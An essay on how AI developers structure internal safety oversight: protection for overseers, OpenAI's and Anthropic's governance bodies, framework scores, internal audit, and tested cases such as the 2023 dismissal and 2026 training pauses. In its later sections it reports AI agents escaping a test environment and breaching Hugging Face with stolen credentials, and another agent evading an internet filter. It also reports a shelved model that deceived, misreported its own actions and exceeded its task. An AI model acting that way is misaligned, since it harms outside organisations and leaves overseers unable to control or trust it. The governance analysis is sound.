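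A duty to report to an outside body makes it harder to remove an overseer quietly, though it prevents nothing by itself. The duty is worthwhile if the outside body can act on a report, as a regulator can by suspending a licence, but it may not be if the body is a committee that can only express concern. Like a separate reporting line, the duty also makes staff more guarded.

Several rival overseers seem to offer the best protection against a chief executive who wants to silence oversight, but only if different people appoint and pay them. If he has an even chance of silencing each of three overseers, and the attempts are independent, his chance of silencing all three is one in eight. The attempts are not independent when one person can dismiss every overseer, which is how 17 inspectors general lost their posts on the same day.

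Outside enforcement is probably more important than any other safeguard. A chief executive can withdraw any protection he has granted the oversight body, so a modest protection enforced by an outsider may be more effective than a strong one in the company's own rules. Even outside enforcement may not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days.

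### An overseer whom nobody can remove

Each of these safeguards invites the objection that nobody controls an overseer who cannot be removed. Chief Justice Roberts made a similar argument in Slaughter, as quoted by PJ Media. He argued that a president needs officers he can trust, so neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". In his view, only officers whom the president can remove are accountable to him, and through him to the people.

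The objection is a good one, because a permanent overseer can be lazy, captured or wrong, and the chain of monitors then ends with her instead of the chief executive. But Roberts's argument relies on the voters at the end of his chain, who may vote against a president for removing a good inspector. A chief executive answers to a board and shareholders, who may profit from whatever the overseer wanted to stop.

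A company can also make removal difficult without making it impossible. Suppose ten of its fifty overseers are bad at their job. Acting alone, the chief executive would remove nine of the ten, but also half of the forty good ones, because they had annoyed him. Now suppose he needs the consent of an outside panel, which agrees to four in five of his justified requests and one in ten of his unjustified ones. He would then remove about seven bad overseers and two good ones. The company would keep two more bad overseers than if he had acted alone, but also eighteen more good ones. The panel could itself be captured, though its only power would be to refuse removals.

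An overseer's protection from dismissal should depend on her powers. If she can only look and report, her mistakes do limited harm because other people decide how to respond, so she can safely have a long term and be very hard to dismiss. If she can halt work, a mistake may delay the company's work by a month, and somebody needs to be able to correct it quickly. An outside panel could do this without dismissing her. It could have the power to overturn a stop order within days, but need much stronger grounds to remove the overseer who gave it.

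## How AI developers arrange internal safety oversight

At the largest AI developers, most of the people who can halt a release work far from the teams that train the models, while most of those close to the teams answer to managers who want the release. The companies describe parts of these arrangements in their safety frameworks, which are published rules on what risks they measure and what they must do when a model reaches a given threshold. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general and Anthropic's stock-market prospectus add some detail.

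### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different functions oversees the framework and recommends safeguards for each model, but it cannot insist on them. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Leadership can even decide without the group (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

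Leaders of several functions probably know a good deal about the work, but they may sometimes have to judge projects that they also want to finish. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examined an earlier version of the framework, which gave the group's members little protection. The chief executive appointed them after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and nothing prevented him from removing them. The group could also recommend doing nothing if it decided that a danger was not real. The board therefore relied on people chosen by the chief executive to give it the information it would need to overrule him.

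Suppose OpenAI's technical staff notice 90 per cent of serious dangers and the advisory group passes two thirds of those on to the board. A board that acted on every warning would then stop 60 per cent of serious dangers. If the board also had its own staff, who found half of the remaining 40 per cent, it would stop 80 per cent with the same authority.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the commercial company. In early 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as able to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. When OpenAI restructured that October, it wrote a stronger version of this power into the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the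 release. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must also give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The committee's stop authority is strong and harder to withdraw than most internal powers. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to that authority, OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his written consent, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The commercial directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security, so they cannot justify a risky release by citing shareholders' interests.

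But someone has to decide what counts as a safety and security matter, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the term, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. Mandatory review is weaker in any organisation where the people under review decide which of their decisions qualify. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It says these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which leaves it unclear which decisions reach either body.

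### Who sits on OpenAI's committee

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the commercial one. He can attend all the commercial board's meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. Under the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), a second nonprofit director had to be off the commercial board within a year.

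In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who was not also a commercial director. The directors on both boards included two recent appointees whose companies are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Later that month, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board, and he attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he would serve on the committee too, so at least two of its members, he and Kolter, are not commercial directors.

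One advantage of overlap is that a director who sits on both boards hears about a product long before it reaches the committee. But the same director may have spent months approving the budget and launch date of the model that the committee now wants to delay. Ellen Aprill, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, said it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. OpenAI has to train these directors every year on their duties to each board. The training may remind them of the conflict, but the conflict remains.

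Christiano's appointment is some evidence that the nonprofit does not choose only people who will reassure the company. He wrote in his statement that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

The committee's greater weakness is probably its lack of staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Such staff may exist without public evidence of them. If they don't, the nonprofit could get them quite easily, because the company must provide any staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the memorandum gives the nonprofit's board the final decision.

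The people who assess catastrophic risks in detail work under OpenAI's management. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which had done this work. OpenAI denied this, but both sides accept that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for subjects such as biological risk and cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI said these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

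Specialists inside existing teams may see more of the daily work than a separate team would. Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture. This matters if a danger involves two subjects, such as a model that is only moderately good at both biology and hacking but could combine them. The arrangement also gives Jain considerable influence over what her superiors learn.

The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a system in which researchers tell senior safety and alignment leaders when a model has behaved in ways nobody intended, and those leaders decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI also announced that it would disclose such incidents publicly, which makes it harder for a manager to conceal one, provided that the senior leaders decide to pursue it.

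### Anthropic's trust, founders and scaling officer

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose the other three directors.

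The trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three only if they all vote the same way, so losing a single vote would defeat them. Suppose the board votes on a stop order that the founders' directors all oppose, and each of the trust's directors has an 80 per cent chance of supporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all four support it is 41 per cent. Directors talk to each other, so the real chance could be much higher or lower.

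It is also unclear whether such a vote would take place. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, so the trust was initially only partly independent of the people it might have to overrule.

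Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025, the officer approved relevant decisions to train or release models and made sure the policy had enough resources. The officer and the chief executive both received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then passed their decisions on to the board and the trust.

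Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. Complaints about the officer's own conduct could go to members of the board instead, which is sensible because a complaint is not much use if only the person it concerns receives it.

Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer helped make decisions or checked the people who made them. An officer who approves a release together with the chief executive has a reason to defend it, much as the Red Army's commissars had a reason to defend any order they had signed. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so some of these duties may have changed.

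### What four other developers have written down

The safety frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had published by late 2025 contain much less about oversight. Microsoft came closest to establishing who is responsible for a risk, by delegating risk management to named senior posts. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the framework does not clearly define that officer's responsibilities. The framework is subject to Microsoft's ordinary corporate governance, including independent internal audit, but it is unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that people followed the procedures.

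Meta described how a leadership team decides on releases and planned to consult outside experts "where relevant", but it did not explicitly assign anyone to challenge the leadership's decisions. Google DeepMind said that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to its framework, but did not make clear whether they advise or oversee. Its framework supplements Google's other safety practices, so some of the oversight may be described elsewhere.

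xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had vague rules for release decisions and no structured reporting of risks to senior managers or the board. It committed to reviewing its own compliance regularly, but not to independent reviews. It also said it might survey employees about important future developments in AI, which could reveal concerns if employees trusted the company to act on their answers.

The table compares these arrangements with the features of the full design. The entries for Anthropic's officer and the last four companies are based on frameworks from 2025.

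| Body or company | Presence in units | Appointment power | Stop authority | Independent reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Partial: members lead functions | None described | No: it recommends | No: leadership decides |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | None known | Only through the nonprofit's board, which chooses commercial directors | Yes: it can halt a release | Yes: to the nonprofit's board |
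| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | None described | Four of seven directors | None described | Yes: outside management |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff can report breaches | None described | Approves decisions with the chief executive | Partial: reports reach the board and trust |
| Google DeepMind | None described | None described | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | None described | None described | Leadership decides | None described |
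| Microsoft | Senior executives manage risks | None described | No separate body described | Internal audit, scope unclear |
| xAI | None described | None described | Unclear | None described |

### Appointment power that stops at the board

OpenAI's nonprofit alone appoints the directors of its commercial company, and it can remove them. Anthropic's trust has less power than this, and neither body has a say in who leads the teams that train models. A researcher who wants to lead such a team has to impress the managers above her and may never meet a trustee.

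The overseers might still influence lower-level appointments through the people they choose. China's Central Committee relied on this kind of influence from 1984, but it had party committees at every level below it. At an AI developer, ordinary managers make the appointments below the board.

Suppose people who share the overseers' priorities choose someone who also shares them nine times out of ten, and people who don't share them never do. If the overseers choose the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, he chooses a head of research and she chooses the team leaders, then about 66 per cent of the team leaders will share the overseers' priorities. This figure is optimistic for companies run by their founders. Directors who would prefer someone else must dismiss the founder, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows how difficult it is to make a dismissal last.

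Caputo wanted safety overseers to be independent within the company as well as on the board. He proposed that the board ratify appointments to OpenAI's Preparedness team and advisory group, that their members be protected from removal, and that their funding not depend on the company's growth. He modelled this on independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court has since weakened protections against removal at many such agencies, but its ruling does not stop a company from protecting its own overseers.

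Caputo conceded that this would slow the company and take resources from useful products. It would also leave managers in control of promotions in the training teams, so it would do more to protect warnings than to direct the teams' work. A smaller first step might be to require the committee's consent before OpenAI appoints or dismisses its head of safety. The specialists on several catastrophic risks now report to everyone above them through this one post.

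### An assessment of twelve safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest with 50 per cent, followed by Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 with 25 each, and Google DeepMind and xAI with 10 each. Eight developers scored zero on having a senior executive dedicated to risk. Only G42 had a formal risk committee of managers, made up of its general counsel and three officers responsible for AI or technology risk.

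Developers could improve their governance mostly by adopting existing practices. A company that adopted the best commitment made by any of the twelve assessed companies on each governance criterion would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent. This was the largest such gap in the assessment. Developers can borrow more from other industries on governance than on measuring whether a model is dangerous, which nobody has much experience of doing.

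Nvidia's framework included one of the few commitments that resemble the embedded part of the design. It described teams responsible for risk management with "the authority and expertise to intervene", interviews with engineers about early signs of risk, and regular safety drills. It did not specify the exact roles, so it is unclear whether these people answer to anyone outside the units.

All these scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it writes. OpenAI received 90 per cent for having an advisory committee, even though its leaders can decide without it. A company that scored zero on internal audit may well have auditors who check its accounts, and perhaps its AI controls, without mentioning them in its framework. The scores also depend on the reviewers' judgement and on a benchmark from an earlier paper led by one of them. The scores are still a useful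 record of commitments that outsiders could hold a company to, and most companies had made none on internal audit.

### The case for internal audit

An internal audit team checks a company's controls and reports to the board, independently of management. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) describes it as the last of three lines in a company's risk management. The people who build and sell the product are responsible for its risks, risk specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works.

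In the invented company, the engineers and their managers would be in the first line, the fifty overseers in the second and the auditors in the third. The auditors would therefore help oversee the overseers. They could check twenty recent releases to find out whether the overseers saw each one in time, what they recommended, and whether anyone overruled them. The auditors would not halt anything themselves, so their findings would have an effect only if the board were willing to act on them.

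Schuett argued that internal auditors could find safety practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and take reports from whistleblowers. He also warned that they slow work down, that senior management can capture them, and that they help only if they can recognise a bad practice. The empirical studies he cites link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These findings are encouraging, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, and fraud leaves more traces than a mistaken belief that a model is safe.

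*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers most of the practical difficulties, starting with what auditors should examine. In a model audit, they check, for example, whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can really do. This addresses the danger directly, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay releases and quickly goes out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. It also does not protect the model from theft.

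Auditors can instead examine the systems around a model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Gomez and colleagues rate the cost and delay as moderate, partly because auditors with ordinary computer security skills can do much of the work. Checking the company's governance is the cheapest option. The auditors examine who can approve a release, how warnings reach the board and who can override a control. Their findings stay valid for longer because these arrangements seldom change.

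A developer that has no internal audit should probably start by auditing its governance. The audit could show that nobody with the power to stop the release had read the test results, though it would not show whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Outside organisations already test models for some developers, but there is little evidence that anyone checks whether the companies follow their own frameworks.

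Staffing involves a trade-off between secrecy and independence. Employees pose less of a security risk when they see sensitive material, but the company controls their careers. An outside firm is more independent, but it would have to send its staff into one of the most secretive parts of the industry. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal chief audit executive run the function and bring in outside specialists. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more pollution once the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them, so the board should probably choose any outside firm.

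Audit frequency matters because the work changes quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appeared roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about three would appear between annual audits. Quarterly audits would keep up, but they would take time from the safety teams being audited. Auditing different subjects at different intervals makes more sense. For example, auditors could review who can approve a release every year and quickly check the records after each release.

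Auditors can use interviews and incident records to check whether the people who are supposed to make decisions, according to the organisation chart, really do. To find out whether monitoring worked, they may also need logs, code and test results that a competitor or a foreign government would like to steal. A company can give different auditors different levels of access, let them read the most sensitive material only in a secure room, or limit how long they have access. These precautions slow audits, and a manager who wants to obstruct one can use security as an excuse. The board, rather than the managers being audited, should therefore settle disputes about access.

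### What outside rules ask of internal bodies

In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the law on powerful general-purpose AI by signing a code of practice. Gomez and colleagues summarise commitment 8 of the code as requiring signatories to assign responsibility for checking whether they manage systemic risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not specify who does the checking, so an internal audit team would satisfy it, but a much weaker arrangement might too.

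California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter a company by itself. Even if the state detected every violation, a company that gained $10 million by breaking its framework to release a model a week early would still profit, apart from any damage to its reputation.

Penalties for breaking a framework also give companies a reason to promise less in it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain called the new framework a watered-down version and complained that, unlike the older one, it does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether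 a model has crossed a threshold. It also complained that the new framework largely covers models released outside the company.

OpenAI's most detailed rules on internal oversight may be the hardest for an outsider to enforce. There is an innocent explanation, since a lawyer would advise a company not to turn every good intention into a legal duty. The rules may also change soon, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

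In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A board committee alone would add little at OpenAI, which already has one that can halt releases. OpenAI had also agreed with California to set up a separate audit and risk committee of independent directors. A board committee could make more difference at companies that don't have one like this, if its members have their own sources of information.

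### Counting the overseers, and the agents they oversee

These companies are hard to compare with the hypothetical one, where one person in a hundred is an overseer. At the top, Anthropic's trust has five seats, its scaling officer is one person, and G42's risk committee has four members. Public figures for lower levels are very poor, and as Aprill pointed out, the companies do not have to disclose much.

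Caputo wrote in 2024 that almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers had left since the old board lost its fight with Altman. This figure is two years old, lacks a total, and counts researchers, many of whom may never have had oversight duties. A better count would separate safety research from oversight. If a developer with 5,000 staff employed 250 safety researchers, of whom 20 could take a concern to the board, its safety staff would be 5 per cent of the total but its overseers only 0.4 per cent.

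Even an accurate headcount would leave out part of the work, because developers now also have to oversee AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. Around the time of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An overseer who spent one minute on each would need nearly 1,170 hours, or about two thirds of a working year.

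Companies therefore have to use automated monitors for most of the reading. OpenAI wrote in November that it now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools. People still have to investigate what the monitors flag. If that were 1 per cent of those 70,000 items, and each took an hour, an overseer would need 700 hours. That is manageable for one incident but not for one every week.

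Power over careers has no direct equivalent for AI agents, which are not promoted. The nearest thing to appointment power is deciding which models may work inside the company and what they can access. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) recommended rules on who may use advanced models internally and for what. They also recommended a new board to oversee decisions about internal use and a new team to enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. They were worried that a model might secretly pursue its own aims while a company used it to do AI research, in which case a review only before public release would come too late.

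OpenAI's reviews before internal use partly implement this proposal. The company also tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. This resembles planting violations to see whether an overseer notices them, and the company can repeat it as often as it likes. These exercises test the barriers and perhaps the monitors, but a board would also want to know how often people act on the alerts they receive.

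## What happened when internal safety oversight at AI developers was tested

An oversight body's formal powers matter most when it wants to stop something that the company wants to do. This has happened several times at AI developers since 2023. The public record is probably a biased sample, because dismissals make the news and an overseer quietly persuading a manager to fix a fault does not. Companies also like to publicise their own caution. The cases still provide some evidence about which of the six premises hold when the company and its overseers disagree.

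### The board that dismissed OpenAI's chief executive

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors made the decision, which they were entitled to make. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

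In this case the board depended on the staff more than the staff depended on the board, because Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. This contradicts premise 3, that staff depend on whoever controls their careers. The employees also organised in only a weekend, whereas Mosca expected a few people acting together to beat a larger number who were each acting alone.

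It is less clear that Altman's dismissal was a test of safety oversight. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. It found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

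The two accounts can largely be reconciled. A board cannot oversee safety if it cannot trust what its chief executive tells it about safety, even if no particular product worries it. But the directors never publicly named a danger they wanted to stop, and they gave the staff very little explanation. The crisis is therefore good evidence that a board may be unable to remove a popular chief executive. It is much weaker evidence that a board could not halt a dangerous product, since some of the 700 employees might have sided with directors who had described one.

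### The Superalignment team's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Sutskever led the team with another researcher, Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, saying it was integrating the work into its other research. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

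The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was based on OpenAI's computing power in mid-2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and the number tripled each year, for a total of 4,000 units over four years. If the team got 20 units every year, it would receive 80 in total, or 2 per cent.

Superalignment was a research team and could not halt anything, so its end did not remove a check on the company. The case is relevant to premise 6 because it suggests how a company's leaders may treat a safety commitment that nobody can enforce. The team's leaders could ask for the computing power and complain when they didn't get it, but their only other option was to resign.

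### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed this pledge when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the decision itself, but it is not publicly known whether its trustees or its scaling officer wanted the change.

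A reasonable argument for requiring a significant lead is that if a careful company stops and its rivals don't, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies. But this condition makes the promise much weaker when several companies are close together, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners. Suppose an overseer can prove that safeguards are inadequate in 60 per cent of the cases where they are, and the company has a significant lead a quarter of the time. She could invoke the rule in 60 per cent of those cases under the old pledge, but in only 15 per cent under the new one, assuming that her ability to prove the problem is independent of the company's lead.

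A pledge is not necessary for a pause, however. Six months after dropping it, Anthropic stopped some of its training anyway.

### The pauses of 2026

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. They were looking for information they needed for a task. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that rewards a model for success. The pause covered training that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

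At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some of them as early as April. A month later, it announced that it had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter that restricted its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. The Press Trust of India treated the chatbot incident as the trigger, while the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents that OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier, in which its agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

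Three days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* notes that, among other improvements, the model gave up less often on hard tasks. This may be part of the same problem, since a model that keeps trying has more reason to ignore a boundary.

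### Whether overseers or incidents caused the pauses

All of these stoppages came within eleven weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that the attack was a major cause. The first alarm also came from Hugging Face, so the August pause is poor evidence that internal overseers can find a danger in time. It does show that the company could stop some of its training once it knew of the danger.

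OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence in favour of internal oversight. The model had not harmed anybody in public, but the company's own researchers flagged its behaviour, and OpenAI relied on their findings when it gave up a launch that was a month away. The timing was awkward, because the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (The Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

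But this was a fairly easy test of premise 6. Customers do not want a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so a manager who cared only about sales might have delayed this one too. It would be harder to shelve a model that customers loved but that carried a small risk of disaster. Press reports quoted Jain's explanation without identifying who had made the decision, so it is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee was involved.

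A public incident can also make leaders more likely to act on internal overseers' warnings. Suppose overseers notice 60 per cent of serious dangers. If leaders act on 20 per cent of the warnings before an incident and 70 per cent afterwards, the share of serious dangers the company stops rises from 12 to 42 per cent, even though the overseers are no better at their job. This seems the most plausible explanation of what happened in 2026. If it is right, the effect may wear off, and the test will be whether developers still shelve models after a year without a public incident.

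Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. The same test results could have led to a release under a different chief executive or in a quarter when the company was more desperate. This objection applies to any internal body whose authority comes from the people it restrains. It shows that nobody outside OpenAI could have made the company listen to its overseers, but not that the overseers did a bad job.

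### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, three days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack.

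The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report that appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It begins with a disagreement about how AI models should think. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can read it and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability. By the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing new designs for models that could reason for longer while writing down less.

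Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others at the company had written a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version with Greenblatt, after removing company secrets, he said, and with permission to talk to him about the subject.

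Greenblatt also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, because METR had hired him to help read the logs. Korbak said he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People at OpenAI already disagreed about how much METR should see. One vice-president wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

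On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies having leaked anything to The Information, and the three deny having shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

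OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. They said that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They did not describe the breach, because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

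The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons, none of them in writing. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR but had not told him what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The reason given to Wang was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she had then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately.

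### Weighing the two accounts

OpenAI's account is plausible in outline. A company with valuable designs has to be able to dismiss people who give them away, and it may have had good reason to be nervous. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that police had arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meetings a few weeks earlier. The company had also tolerated a good deal of open criticism, which does not fit well with dismissing people simply for speaking up. Korbak, for example, had posted that he was quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

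OpenAI's account is weak because it leaves out what the researchers did. Wang says she was told she was dismissed for accessing the email, but OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. The spokeswoman also said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not disclosed the other reasons, which are presumably the important ones.

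The researchers also have an interest in having their version believed, and part of it is hard to check because some of the messages no longer exist. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. That may well be true, but someone who handles secrets and talks to outsiders does better to keep a record that could clear them. Balesni wasn't certain of a political motive. He said in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him wished it had just been a badly executed investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

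thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary that is critical of the company, observed that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's past. In April 2024 it had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. But a company's reputation is weak evidence about what three people did with their phones.

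Whoever is right, managers investigated the three, judged the evidence and dismissed them, and no independent person is known to have reviewed the decision. So the people whose work the three were questioning held the power over careers that overseers have under premise 3. The three sent their letter to the board members, the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups only after they had lost their jobs. The committee could still examine the evidence in confidence and announce whether the evidence supported the dismissals. That would protect the company's secrets and the researchers' privacy, and colleagues would learn more from it than from another management statement.

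### The effect on colleagues

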